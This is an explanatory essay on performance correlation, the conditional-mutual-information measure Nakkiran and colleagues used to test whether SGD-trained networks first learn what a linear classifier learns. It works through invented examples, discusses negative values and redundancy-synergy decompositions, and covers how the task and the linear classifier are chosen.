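# Measuring how much of a neural network's performance a linear classifier explains

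## The question and the background it needs

Performance correlation measures how much of a neural network's success at predicting labels a simpler classifier accounts for. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* to study what networks learn first. SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks. Performance correlation is based on conditional mutual information, a standard quantity from information theory. In the main experiments the simpler classifier is linear, meaning it multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold.

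Suppose a network and a linear classifier each sort the same 100 test photographs into animals and objects, and each gets 75 right. These scores are not enough to tell whether the network has learned the same thing as the linear classifier, because they don't show which 25 photographs each one got wrong. If both get the same 25 wrong, they give the same answer on all 100, since there are only two labels. If their mistakes never overlap, they agree on only 50 photographs, and the network is right on every photograph the linear classifier gets wrong. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on an average of 62.5 photographs.

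### Classifiers, training and testing

A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to every possible input. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) illustrates the linear kind with mangoes. Each mango has a colour and a softness, so it is a point in a square, and a linear classifier is a straight line across the square with the mangoes it predicts to be good on one side. Images work the same way but have more measurements. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers per image. A linear classifier gives each number a weight that stays the same whatever the other pixels show, so it cannot use a pattern in which a bright pixel counts only if another pixel is dark.

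A neural network computes many weighted sums in layers, with a non-linear step between layers, and can represent patterns of that sort. SGD finds the weights, starting from random values. At each step it takes a small random batch of training examples, works out how a small change in each weight would affect the error on that batch, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce that error. A run takes thousands of steps. One pass through the whole training set is called an epoch.

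Researchers usually save copies of the network's weights during training. Each copy, or checkpoint, is a complete classifier they can test on its own, so a training run yields a series of classifiers. F_t denotes the labels the network predicts after t training steps, shortened to F where the step does not matter. L denotes the linear classifier's predictions, and Y denotes the true labels.

The test set consists of examples that the researchers kept out of training. Accuracy on it estimates how well a classifier will generalize, meaning how well it will do on new data. A classifier overfits when it fits accidents of its training examples, such as a few wrong labels, and does worse on new data as a result. A large network can get every training example right, so a perfect training score doesn't show whether it generalizes well or has overfitted.

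### Measuring success in bits

Nakkiran and colleagues score a classifier by how much information its predictions carry about the true labels. Pinkard and Waller (2022), in *A visual introduction to information theory*, equate gaining information with ruling out possibilities. Ruling out possibilities that together hold half of the probability gains one bit.

Take a fair coin under a cup. Someone who lifts the cup rules out heads or tails, each with probability one half, and gains one bit. Entropy, H, is the average number of bits that a person gains by learning an outcome, and so it also measures how uncertain the person was beforehand. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of only 0.469 bits, because its outcome is seldom a surprise. For two outcomes with probabilities p and 1 − p the formula is

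h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

and h goes by the name of binary entropy.

Now let Ann glimpse the fair coin and call it out. She is right three times in four, equally often for heads and for tails. A listener starts with one bit of uncertainty, and after her call has h(0.75) = 0.811 bits left. The difference, 0.189 bits, is the mutual information between her call and the coin. In symbols,

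I(F;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|F),

where H(Y|F) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows F. If Ann guessed at random the mutual information would be zero, and if she were always right it would be the full bit.

Conditional mutual information brings in a second person. Ben also glimpses the coin and is also right three times in four. How much does Ann's call add for a listener who has already heard Ben's? The definition is the same as before, with Ben's call L already in hand:

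I(F;Y|L) = H(Y|L) − H(Y|F,L).

Ben's call alone leaves the listener with 0.811 bits of uncertainty. If Ann always repeats Ben's call, she removes none of it, and I(F;Y|L) is 0. If the two glimpse the coin independently, they agree on 62.5% of tosses, and when they agree they are right 90% of the time. When they disagree, the listener has even odds. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.668 bits, so Ann adds 0.143 bits of information.

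It is also possible, though odd, that they never make a mistake on the same toss. Their calls then agree half the time, in which case both are right, and when they disagree each is equally likely to be right. The remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, and Ann's call adds 0.311 bits. This is more than the 0.189 bits it gives alone, because whether the two calls match is also informative.

These are the same possibilities as in the photograph example, with the network in Ann's place and the linear classifier in Ben's. Both classifiers score 75% in every case, but the network adds 0, 0.143 or 0.311 bits of information about Y to what the linear classifier provides. Performance correlation is I(F;Y) minus this added information.

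The coin also gives the conversion from accuracy to bits. When the two classes are equally common and a classifier errs equally often in both directions, its predictions carry

I(F;Y) = 1 − h(accuracy).

| Accuracy | Information about the label, in bits |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 |
| 58% | 0.019 |
| 75% | 0.189 |
| 80% | 0.278 |
| 87% | 0.443 |
| 100% | 1 |

The four accuracies between chance and perfection are roughly what Nakkiran and colleagues report for the best linear classifier on each of their four tasks. The best linear classifier reaches 58% at telling the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the last five, 75% at telling animals from objects, 80% on an artificial task and 87% at telling the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The formula gives the corresponding values in bits.

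Bits increase with accuracy, but very unevenly. Raising accuracy from 50% to 58% adds 0.019 bits, while raising it from 80% to 87%, a slightly smaller step, adds nearly nine times as much. A graph in bits therefore flattens the curve at the very beginning of training, when a network is only just better than chance.

The formula holds only if the two classes are balanced and errors are equally likely in both. If 90% of examples belong to one class, a classifier that always predicts that class has 90% accuracy but carries no information about the label. If the classes are balanced but all the errors fall in one class, the formula gives too low a value. At 80% accuracy, such a classifier carries 0.396 bits, while the formula gives 0.278.

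### Why anyone wanted such a measure

The question is motivated by an experiment that Zhang, Bengio and colleagues reported in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They trained a network with about 1.6 million weights on CIFAR-10, without any of the usual methods for preventing overfitting. It classified every training image and 85.75% of the test images correctly. Then they replaced the training labels with random ones and trained the same network again. The labels now had no relation to the images, but the network still reached 100% accuracy on the training set. Its test accuracy was 9.78%, about what guessing gives with ten classes.

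The standard theory explains good generalization by limits on what a model can fit, but a network that can fit random labels has no useful limit of that kind. Such a network must also have solutions that fit the real training labels but generalize badly. In *What do deep networks learn and when do they learn it*, Theodosis gives the extreme case of a function that matches every training label but takes random values everywhere else, so it would never generalize.

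Why does training not end up at one of the bad solutions? Nakkiran and colleagues concluded that generalization must depend on the training algorithm and on the weights it starts from. Zhang and colleagues had already given this idea some support by pointing out that, for linear models, SGD always converges to a solution with small weights, even without an explicit penalty on large ones. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes it as a common belief that gradient-based training is inherently biased toward solutions that generalize. But nobody had established in what sense SGD's solutions are simple, or how it arrives at them.

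One weakness of the argument is that bad solutions could exist but be so rare that almost any method would miss them. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) proves a result along these lines for a learner that picks weights uniformly at random from all those, within fixed bounds, that fit the training data. Nobody could run this learner in practice, but it has no preference for simplicity. It still generalizes, given enough data, if some much smaller network could have explained the labels. This happens because a large network can imitate a small one in so many ways that the good settings of the weights outnumber the bad ones.

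*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) is similarly cautious about the random-label experiments. It interprets them as ruling out explanations based on architecture alone, and treats the algorithm's bias as one of several candidate explanations, along with the geometry of the data and the size of the weights.

It therefore no longer seems safe to say that generalization has to come from SGD. This somewhat weakens the motive for the 2019 paper but barely affects its measurements. A random draw has no early or late phase, so Madhow and Wang's theorem has no bearing on the order in which SGD learns things.

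### The two claims

Nakkiran and his Harvard colleagues Gal Kaplun, Dimitris Kalimeris, Tristan Yang, Benjamin Edelman, Fred Zhang and Boaz Barak presented their paper at NeurIPS 2019, a major machine-learning conference. They make two claims about a training run.

One result is that early in training, a linear classifier can account for nearly all of the network's improvement at predicting labels. This continues until the network does about as well as that classifier. The authors regard this as the main new finding.

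The other is that the network keeps doing well on the examples that the linear classifier handles, even if training continues until the network fits every training example. Other researchers had seen signs of this before.

The second claim matters for generalization because theory can explain why linear classifiers generalize. Sterkenburg and colleagues complain that recent explanations of deep learning appeal to the simplicity of individual trained models, although they know of no theorem that connects such simplicity to success on new data. The classical theorems concern whole classes of models. Linear classifiers form a class with limited capacity, so with enough training examples, these theorems give good reason to expect a linear classifier to do about as well on new data as on the training data. If a network keeps what the linear classifier got right, theory can explain why that part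 of its performance generalizes. The size of that part depends on the task. Where the best linear classifier reaches 58% accuracy, that part is at most about 0.019 bits, and everything the network learns beyond it needs another explanation.

Both claims are qualified by "in natural settings", which refers to the kinds of architecture, starting weights and data that people use in practice, with training by plain SGD and no extra devices to favour simple solutions. The qualification is needed because some problems have no linear part to learn first. Theodosis, in lecture notes on Barak's blog, describes parity problems, where each input is +1 or −1 and the label is the product of a hidden subset of the inputs. When the subset has more than one member, no linear function of the inputs has any correlation with the label. A small network can compute the answer, but the number of steps SGD needs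 to find it grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

The first claim is about the network's predictions on the task's data. Nakkiran and colleagues explicitly deny that the network itself is linear early in training, with a straight boundary between its two classes. In one illustration, they trained a small network on points that lay almost along a single line, using labels from a linear classifier, 10% of which were wrong. After a few hundred steps, the network's predictions on the data closely matched a linear classifier's, but its boundary was strongly curved in regions away from the training points. Performance correlation is unaffected by the boundary's shape there, because it depends only on the labels the network predicts for data of the kind the task supplies.

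## How the measure is defined and how it behaves

Performance correlation comes from the chain rule for mutual information. Someone who wants to guess the label Y from both predictions can look at L first and F afterwards, or the other way round. The total information is the same either way, so

I(F,L;Y) = I(L;Y) + I(F;Y|L) = I(F;Y) + I(L;Y|F),

where I(F,L;Y) is the information that the two predictions carry jointly. Rearranging the last two expressions gives two ways to write one quantity, which Nakkiran and colleagues call performance correlation, or μ:

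μ = I(F;Y) − I(F;Y|L) = I(L;Y) − I(L;Y|F).

The left-hand version is the network's information minus what it adds to L, as before, and the right-hand version swaps the two classifiers. A third version follows from applying the chain rule to the information that L and Y jointly carry about F:

μ = I(F;L) − I(F;L|Y).

I(F;L|Y) is the dependence between the two predictions among examples that have the same label. For example, if the network and the linear classifier tend to misclassify the same animal photographs, their predictions are related within that group, and I(F;L|Y) is positive. It is also positive if they tend to misclassify different ones. This third form is the most useful for working out when μ is negative, but the first version of the paper, which Nakkiran and colleagues posted in May 2019, lacked it.

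Each version subtracts a non-negative quantity, so μ cannot exceed I(F;Y), I(L;Y) or I(F;L). A network at chance has I(F;Y) = 0, so μ cannot be positive for it.

When μ equals I(F;Y), the subtracted term I(F;Y|L) is zero. F is then independent of Y given L, so knowing F gives no further information about Y once L is known. For example, among the photographs that L labels "animal", the proportion that really are animals is the same whether the network predicts "animal" or "object". The same is true of the photographs that L labels "object". This condition is weaker than requiring F and L to make the same predictions.

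μ is symmetric in the network F and the linear classifier L. Nakkiran and colleagues interpret it as how much of the network's performance the linear classifier explains, rather than the reverse, because the linear classifier is simpler. Only the explained share, μ divided by I(F;Y), treats the two differently.

### Five networks and one linear classifier

Some invented networks show how μ behaves. Suppose the test set has 200 photographs of animals and 200 of objects, and L classifies 75% of each kind correctly. L's predictions then carry 0.189 bits of information about the label.

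The first network is a noisy copy of L. It takes L's label and flips it at random one time in five, so it is right on 65% of the photographs.

| L predicts | F predicts | Animals | Objects | Percentage that are animals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| animal | animal | 120 | 40 | 75% |
| animal | object | 30 | 10 | 75% |
| object | animal | 10 | 30 | 25% |
| object | object | 40 | 120 | 25% |

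The last column depends on L's prediction but not on F's. The noisy copy carries 1 − h(0.65) = 0.066 bits about the label but adds no information beyond L's predictions, so μ is also 0.066. The explained share is therefore 1, even though the flips destroyed about two thirds of the information in L's predictions.

μ depends only on these eight counts. One of the paper's NeurIPS reviewers praised the measure for depending only on the function that a network computes.

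Now suppose a network is right 75% of the time and its errors are unrelated to L's, as when Ann and Ben glimpsed the coin independently. Of the network's 0.189 bits of information about the label, 0.143 are not provided by L, so μ is 0.046 and the explained share is 0.24. L explains some of the network's performance because both classifiers track the label, which is enough to make them agree more than half the time. An explained share of 0.24 is therefore no evidence that the network resembles L, which is why Nakkiran and colleagues compare their results with a null model.

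A third network is right on all 100 photographs that L gets wrong and predicts at random on the other 300. Its accuracy is 62.5%.

| L predicts | F predicts | Animals | Objects | Percentage that are animals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| animal | animal | 75 | 0 | 100% |
| animal | object | 75 | 50 | 60% |
| object | animal | 50 | 75 | 40% |
| object | object | 0 | 75 | 0% |

This network and L are never both wrong, so whenever they agree, they are both right. When they disagree, L is right 60% of the time. Knowing both outputs leaves an average uncertainty of 0.607 bits, compared with 0.811 bits for L alone. The network therefore adds 0.204 bits to L, although it carries only 0.046 bits by itself, and μ is 0.046 − 0.204, which is −0.159 when calculated from the unrounded figures.

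Of the last two networks, one always predicts the opposite of L and is right 25% of the time. Reversing its predictions recovers those of L, so it carries the same 0.189 bits as L and adds nothing to it. The other network is always right. It carries the full bit, of which L leaves 0.811 bits unexplained, so μ is 0.189.

| Network | Accuracy | Bits about the label | Bits added to L | μ | Explained share |
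| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noisy copy of L | 65% | 0.066 | 0 | 0.066 | 1 |
| Errors unrelated to L's | 75% | 0.189 | 0.143 | 0.046 | 0.24 |
| Right where L is wrong, random elsewhere | 62.5% | 0.046 | 0.204 | −0.159 | −3.5 |
| Reversed copy of L | 25% | 0.189 | 0 | 0.189 | 1 |
| Perfect | 100% | 1 | 0.811 | 0.189 | 0.19 |

The perfect network has the maximum possible μ, 0.189, because its μ equals I(L;Y). An exact copy of L would have the same μ, so μ is not very informative without I(F;Y), which distinguishes the two. A network that goes from copying L to perfect performance can keep μ at 0.189 throughout while its explained share falls from 1 to 0.19. The paper's second claim predicts this pattern for late training.

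### Why not use the mutual information between F and L?

In the published NeurIPS reviews of the paper by Nakkiran and colleagues, one reviewer raised two objections to the measure. The simpler was that I(F;L), the plain mutual information between the two sets of predictions, might work just as well.

The published version of the paper gives the example of a noisy copy much like the one above, except that the noise only turns 1s into 0s. The noise makes I(F;L) small, which suggests the network has little to do with the linear classifier. Yet μ equals I(F;Y), which correctly indicates that L explains all of the network's performance.

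In the worked example, the noisy copy agrees with L on 80% of photographs, so I(F;L) is 1 − h(0.8) = 0.278 bits, out of a possible 1. The third form of μ subtracts the 0.212 bits of dependence that remain among photographs with the same label, because this dependence doesn't contribute to the network's success at telling animals from objects. That leaves 0.066 bits, which is all the information the network has about the label. The 0.278 bits therefore don't mean that L explains about 28% of the network.

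I(F;L) can also overstate how much of a network's performance L explains. Suppose a network makes all 100 of L's mistakes plus another 100 of its own. It agrees with L on 75% of the photographs, which gives I(F;L) = 0.189 bits, but it is right exactly half the time, so there is no performance for L to explain. μ avoids this problem because it cannot exceed I(F;Y).

If I(F;L) is zero, μ cannot be positive, but it can be negative. For example, when Ann and Ben never err on the same toss, their calls match exactly half the time, so I(F;L) is zero, but μ is −0.123. The reviewer's other suspicion, that μ would be zero whenever I(F;L) is zero, is therefore only partly right.

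### A network that learns the other examples first

The reviewer's other, more serious objection was that the curve of μ might look much the same if the network learned early in training to classify correctly all the examples that the linear classifier gets wrong. If so, the curve could not support the claim that networks start by learning what a linear classifier learns.

The answer depends on the photographs that L gets right, which the objection doesn't cover. Three of the five networks above fit the reviewer's description because they are right on every photograph that L gets wrong. They differ only on the 300 photographs that L gets right. The reversed copy gets none of these right, the network that is random on these gets half right, and the perfect network gets them all right.

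For a network that gets half of the 300 right, μ is −0.159, so the curve would differ sharply from the published ones, in which μ rises together with I(F;Y). A network of this kind beats chance only if it gets more than a third of the 300 right. At chance μ is −0.123, and it stays negative as the network gets more of the 300 right, until overall accuracy reaches about 88%. A better-than-chance network that first learned the examples the linear classifier gets wrong would therefore be recognizable by its negative μ.

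The reversed copy is the exception. It correctly classifies only the photographs that L gets wrong, yet its explained share is 1, the same as for an exact copy. The reviewer was right about this case. Reversing the signs of a linear classifier's weights and threshold gives another linear classifier, so a network that always predicts the opposite of L has learned a linear function, even though it classifies poorly. Mutual information is the same for both copies because it ignores which output goes with which class. Counting correct predictions directly would distinguish them. The accuracy scale on the paper's graphs would not, because it converts bits to accuracy by assuming that the network is better than chance, which would put the reversed copy at 75% instead of 25%. This hardly matters in ordinary training, since a network that SGD is fitting to the correct labels is unlikely to settle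 at 25% accuracy on a two-class task.

After reading the authors' reply, the reviewer agreed that "the metric is better than mutual information" and suggested adding the discussion to the paper. But the reviewer left the score unchanged because they doubted how new the experimental findings were.

The published version also rewords its explanation of the first claim. The May 2019 version said that early in training there is often a linear classifier "highly agreeing with the network's predictions". The published version instead describes a linear classifier whose correct predictions highly agree with the network's correct predictions. The new wording emphasizes success at the task, as μ does. But a high explained share guarantees neither kind of agreement. A copy of L with 40% of its labels flipped agrees with L on only 60% of photographs, yet its explained share is still 1. The reversed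 copy also has an explained share of 1, and it has no correct predictions in common with L. The overlap between correct predictions therefore has to be counted separately.

### What a negative value means

An amount of explained performance should not be negative, and Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that negative values complicate their interpretation. The problem is much older than their 2019 paper. They note in another footnote that μ is a known generalization of mutual information to three variables, citing William McGill (1954), who called it interaction information, and Anthony Bell (2003), who called it co-information. Their contribution was to apply it to a network's predictions, a simpler classifier's predictions and the true labels.

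Researchers traditionally took a positive value as a sign of redundancy and a negative value as a sign of synergy (*Redundancy and synergy in dual decompositions of mutual information gain*, 2016), though some authors define interaction information with the opposite sign. Redundancy is information about the label that either prediction provides on its own, while synergy is information available only from the two together.

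The standard example of pure synergy is the exclusive-or. Let F and L be two independent fair coin tosses, and let the label be 1 exactly when they differ. Neither toss alone gives any information about the label, but the two together determine it. I(F;Y) is 0 and I(F;Y|L) is 1, so μ is −1, the lowest value possible with two classes. The network that is right wherever L is wrong shows a milder form of synergy. If its prediction matches L's, both must be correct, but detecting a match requires seeing both predictions.

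Since μ is redundancy minus synergy, a value near zero could mean that there is little of either or a lot of both. Partial information decomposition tries to measure them separately. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed splitting the information that two sources carry about a target into four parts, none of them negative. With F and L as the sources, these are the redundant part R, the parts U_F and U_L that are unique to each classifier, and the synergistic part S. They have to satisfy

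I(F;Y) = R + U_F,

I(L;Y) = R + U_L,

I(F,L;Y) = R + U_F + U_L + S.

Adding the first two equations and subtracting the third gives μ = R − S. But the three equations have four unknowns, as *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026) points out, so the parts depend on how redundancy is measured. For each possible label, Williams and Beer take the smaller of the amounts of information the sources give about it, then average over the labels. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) argues that the result does not fully capture redundancy and offers a geometric alternative. *Synergy, Redundancy and Common Information* (2015) examines a different family of redundancy measures and proves that, for some targets with independent sources, no measure in the family can keep all the parts non-negative. There is still no generally accepted definition of redundancy.

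The choice makes a large difference for classifiers. In the earlier example, the network matches L's 75% accuracy but makes unrelated errors. Each classifier gives 0.189 bits about either label, and Williams and Beer's measure counts all 0.189 bits as redundant, the same as for an exact copy, because it compares only the amounts of information. The two classifiers go wrong on different photographs, which the measure counts as 0.143 bits of synergy. Anyone who used this R in place of μ would conclude that L fully explains the network, even though their errors are unrelated.

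The paper's first claim does not depend on how the dispute is resolved. By the equations above, the information that the network adds to L is I(F;Y|L) = U_F + S. If this is zero, then U_F and S are both zero under any decomposition whose parts cannot be negative, and all of the network's information is redundant with L. If the explained share is below 1, R still lies between μ and I(F;Y), so μ may understate the redundancy but cannot overstate it. For example, an explained share of 0.8 means that at least 80% of the network's information about the label is redundant with L under any such decomposition.

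### Is μ non-negative in practice?

Nakkiran and colleagues say that μ is always non-negative under weak assumptions that hold in practice, and they give two examples. One is that both classifiers have significant test accuracy. The other is that

H(Y|F,L) ≥ min{H(Y|F), H(Y|L)}.

The accuracy condition has no number attached. The network that is right wherever L is wrong has 62.5% accuracy and L has 75%, both better than the 58% that the best linear classifier manages on one of the paper's own tasks, and μ is −0.159. It is also possible to work out how accurate two classifiers have to be before μ cannot be negative. Suppose that both have error rate e, with errors spread evenly over two balanced classes. The least favourable case is the one in which they never make the same mistake, and then

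μ = 1 + 2e − 2h(e).

This value is −0.123 at 75% accuracy and −0.044 at 80%, and it becomes positive only above about 82%. When a network first matches the accuracy of the best linear classifier, accuracy alone would rule out a negative value on the handwritten digits, where that classifier reaches 87%, but not on the other three tasks.

The condition on entropies does guarantee a non-negative μ, but it is far from weak. Learning a second prediction never increases uncertainty on average, so H(Y|F,L) cannot be larger than H(Y|F) or H(Y|L). The inequality can therefore hold only as an equality, which means that one of the two classifiers adds nothing to the other. That is true of the noisy copy, the reversed copy and the perfect network. It already fails for two classifiers with 75% accuracy and unrelated errors, where the left side is 0.668 and the right side 0.811, although μ is positive.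 The exact requirement is that the two predictions together carry no more information than the sum of what they carry separately:

I(F,L;Y) ≤ I(F;Y) + I(L;Y).

The network that is right wherever L is wrong violates this, with 0.393 bits on the left and 0.234 on the right.

The third form, μ = I(F;L) − I(F;L|Y), gives a better reason to expect non-negative values. If the two classifiers' errors are unrelated within each class, the subtracted term is zero and μ equals I(F;L), which is never negative. In the balanced setting used here, more overlap between the mistakes raises μ further. A negative value therefore requires considerably fewer shared mistakes than chance would produce. Two classifiers with 75% accuracy would share 6.25 mistakes per 100 photographs by chance, and μ turns negative only when they share fewer than about 3.6.

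μ is unlikely to be negative when a network and a linear classifier learn from the same photographs, since both will tend to misclassify a blurred or unusual picture. In the experiments of Nakkiran and colleagues, μ stays close to I(F;Y) early in training and close to I(L;Y) later, with no sign of a negative phase. They are probably right that μ will not be negative for data like theirs, but the accuracy of the classifiers is not the reason. If μ were clearly negative on some new task, the explained share would stop making sense as a fraction, but the sign would show that the network was doing disproportionately well on the examples that the linear classifier gets wrong.

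## Choosing the task and the linear classifier

The explained share depends on the task and the linear classifier used as L, and researchers have to choose both. Nakkiran and colleagues used three image tasks and one artificial task.

The first image task is to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The other two use CIFAR-10. One separates animals from objects, using all four object classes (airplane, automobile, ship and truck) but only four of the six animal classes (bird, cat, dog and horse) so that the two sides are equally large. The other separates the first five classes in the standard order (airplane, automobile, bird, cat and deer) from the last five (dog, frog, horse, ship and truck).

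In the artificial task, which they call the high-dimensional sinusoid, each input x is a list of 100 independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The label is

y = sign(w·x + sin(w′·x)),

where w·x is the sum of the entries of x weighted by w. The vector w has length 1 and a random direction, and w′ is perpendicular to it. A sine is never larger than 1, so the sign of w·x alone gives the right label whenever w·x is above 1 or below −1.

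Nakkiran and colleagues do not give the length of w′, which strongly affects how accurate a linear classifier can be. If w′ also has length 1, w′·x is usually small enough that its sine is nearly linear, and a linear classifier that uses both terms can be right on about 96% of inputs. If w′ is very long, the sine oscillates too fast for any linear classifier to use, and the best linear accuracy is about 77%. Their figure of about 80% lies between the two, so anyone repeating the experiment should adjust the length until the best linear classifier reaches that accuracy.

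### What makes a task suitable

The two classes should be about equally common, so that accuracies are easy to convert into bits. The best linear classifier should perform well above chance, because the first claim is about the part of training before the network matches that classifier. On the first-five-against-last-five task, this part covers only about 0.019 bits, which leaves little to measure.

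The task should also leave room for the network to do better than L. Otherwise, we could never observe the network moving beyond the linear classifier, and the two would agree on most examples simply because both were accurate. Two classifiers that each have error rate e can disagree on at most a fraction 2e of the examples. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, prove a bound of this kind and conclude that a less accurate baseline leaves more room for conflicting predictions. The fourth column below applies this bound to the four tasks.

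| Task | Numbers per input | Best linear accuracy | Least possible agreement between two classifiers of that accuracy | Labels used to train L |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, 0–4 against 5–9 | 784 | 87% | 74% | True labels |
| CIFAR-10, animals against objects | 3,072 | 75% | 50% | True labels |
| CIFAR-10, first five against last five | 3,072 | 58% | 16% | Network's predictions at T0 |
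| Sinusoid | 100 | 80% | 60% | True labels |

Distinguishing animals from objects is probably the best compromise among the image tasks. Splitting the classes into the first five and the last five gives the hardest task for a linear classifier, perhaps because it puts similar classes, such as cats and dogs or automobiles and trucks, in opposite groups. This split may also be the most typical of real use. Nakkiran and colleagues found that various networks performed about as well on it as on the full ten-class problem.

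They kept to two classes because linear classifiers are then a natural choice of simplest model and the information measures are easier to estimate. The table of counts for F, L and Y has eight cells with two classes but 1,000 with ten.

### Training L on the true labels

Nakkiran and colleagues say there is a unique best linear classifier for the MNIST, animals-versus-objects and sinusoid tasks. They obtained L by training a linear classifier on the true labels with SGD and the logistic loss.

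The logistic loss is a penalty for each training example. Let m be the distance of the weighted sum from the threshold, positive if the sum is on the correct side and negative if it is on the wrong side. The loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)), which is 0.05 for m = 3, 0.69 for m = 0 and 3.05 for m = −3. SGD needs a smooth penalty because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves the number of mistakes unchanged, so counting mistakes doesn't show how to adjust the weights. For a linear classifier the average loss is also convex, so training can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the best one. Different starting weights therefore lead to essentially the same L if training runs for long enough.

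This method trains L on the same images and labels as the network, without using the network's predictions. A high explained share is therefore fairly strong evidence that the network has learned something close to what a linear classifier would learn on its own.

### Training L on the network's predictions

The method breaks down when many linear classifiers are about equally good. Marx and colleagues give an example with 100 points, 25 at each corner of a square. Points at two opposite corners are positive and the rest are negative. A linear classifier can get at most three corners right, and there are four ways to do this, one for each corner it gets wrong. All four classifiers have 75% accuracy, yet any two disagree on 50 points.

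Suppose a network has learned exactly one of these four classifiers. If L is that same classifier, the explained share is 1. If L is one of the other three, the share is either 0.39 or −1.2, depending on which one. The network is linear in every case, so the low values come entirely from the choice of L.

Real data can show a similar but weaker effect. Using the criminal records of 5,380 people, Marx and colleagues looked for linear classifiers that predict who will be rearrested. They found one that was only about one percentage point less accurate than the best classifier but made the opposite prediction for 17% of people.

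Nakkiran and colleagues faced this problem on the first-five-against-last-five task, where they expected that the linear classifier a network learns would depend on its starting weights. They therefore fitted L to the network. They first found the accuracy of the best linear classifier and set T0 to the step at which the network reached that accuracy. They then trained L on the training images, using the network's predictions at T0 as labels instead of the true labels.

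A network's raw output is a number between 0 and 1, which the researchers normally round to get a label. They report that fitting L to the unrounded outputs did not affect their results.

This procedure biases the result towards a high share because it selects the linear classifier that most resembles the network, then uses that same classifier to explain the network. Nakkiran and colleagues fitted L on training images and took the measurements on test images, which reduces the bias because L gains nothing from copying the network's accidental predictions on particular training images. But L is still the linear classifier that best fits this network, and the null model isn't fitted to the network at all, so a comparison between the two favours L.

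How much this matters depends on the claim. Stated formally, the first claim is that *some* linear classifier accounts for the network's early performance, and searching for one is a fair way to test that. Finding one is still informative, because a linear classifier cannot copy an arbitrary network. But it is weaker evidence that the network has learned what a linear classifier would learn from the true labels.

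A close fit to the network also doesn't guarantee that L is good at the task. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear model to the network's outputs. The linear model explained 92% of the variation (R²) in those outputs but only 67% of the variation in the true costs, compared with 78% for a linear model trained directly on the costs. This was a single small study of numerical predictions, so the size of the gap may not carry over to image classification. But it shows why researchers should check that a fitted L has about as much information about the true labels as the best linear classifier, which the first claim also requires.

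### What "best" leaves open

The linear classifier with the lowest loss need not be the most accurate. Finding the most accurate one is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast on every large problem, and people minimize a convex loss instead. Ben-David, Loker and colleagues (2012), in *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss*, show that this can fail badly with points on a line. Suppose 450 positive points are at 0.01, 450 negative points are at −0.01, 50 positive points are at −1 and 50 negative points are at 1. Predicting "positive" to the right of zero classifies 900 of the 1,000 points correctly. But the 100 distant points dominate the logistic loss, so the classifier that minimizes it predicts "positive" to the left of zero and classifies only those 100 correctly.

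Theoretical guarantees are better for smoother data. Ji, Ahn and colleagues (2022) prove in *Agnostic Learnability of Halfspaces via Logistic Loss* that under certain smoothness conditions, the error rate of the lowest-loss classifier is at most a constant and a logarithmic factor above the best possible. But the constant is unspecified, and the best linear classifiers on these four tasks already have error rates of 13% to 42%, so we can't use the theorem to estimate the gap here. If L is less accurate than the best linear classifier, the network catches up with L sooner and T0 comes too early. To reduce the gap, Ji and colleagues propose continuing to train from the logistic solution with a loss that penalizes only misclassified points, which takes little compute.

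Another choice is how to regularize L, usually by adding a penalty on large weights to the loss. Stopping training early has a similar effect. Either can change L's predictions without changing its accuracy much. Varying the penalty is an easy way to produce alternative versions of L, but it doesn't produce the full range of linear classifiers with similar accuracy. On the criminal records, Marx and colleagues trained 1,100 linear classifiers with different penalties, and the largest disagreement with their baseline was 7%. A search over all linear classifiers of similar accuracy gave the 17% mentioned above.

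L can also be trained alongside the network, so that the two are compared at the same step, as in *The Surprising Simplicity of the Early-Time Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2020). On CIFAR-10 cats and horses, shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels, the test losses of L and of two networks were almost identical for about 1,000 steps. This comparison is stricter than one with an L that has already been trained, because L has to match the network's progress as well as its eventual predictions.

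Their theory sometimes requires giving the linear model an extra input computed from the length of x (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). The model is then no longer linear in the pixels. In an artificial task where the target depended on this length, the linear model followed the network much better with the extra input than without it.

Preprocessing that rescales pixels or subtracts their averages doesn't change the set of possible linear classifiers, though it can affect which one SGD reaches in a limited time. Shrinking the images removes some classifiers from that set, and adding computed features introduces new ones. To support a claim about linear functions of the image, L should get the same pixels as the network, with no added features.

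### Why a linear probe is no substitute

Researchers often train linear classifiers on a network's internal values instead of its inputs. Alain and Bengio (2016) call these classifiers probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They train each probe to predict an image's true label from the values that a hidden layer computes for that image, without changing the network.

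A probe is linear in the hidden values, but these are usually non-linear functions of the pixels. This non-linearity can make a large difference even before training. Alain and Bengio placed probes throughout an untrained network for recognizing MNIST digits and found that its random layers reduced the error rate from 8% to 2%. Those layers had learned nothing, so the improvement came only from their non-linear mixing of the pixels.

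Probes measure whether information about the label is easy to read from a layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that a successful probe does not show that the network depends on that information. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) points out that even at the last hidden layer, a probe measures the quality of the layer's values, not whether the network's own classifier uses them correctly. Performance correlation instead starts from the labels that the network predicts.

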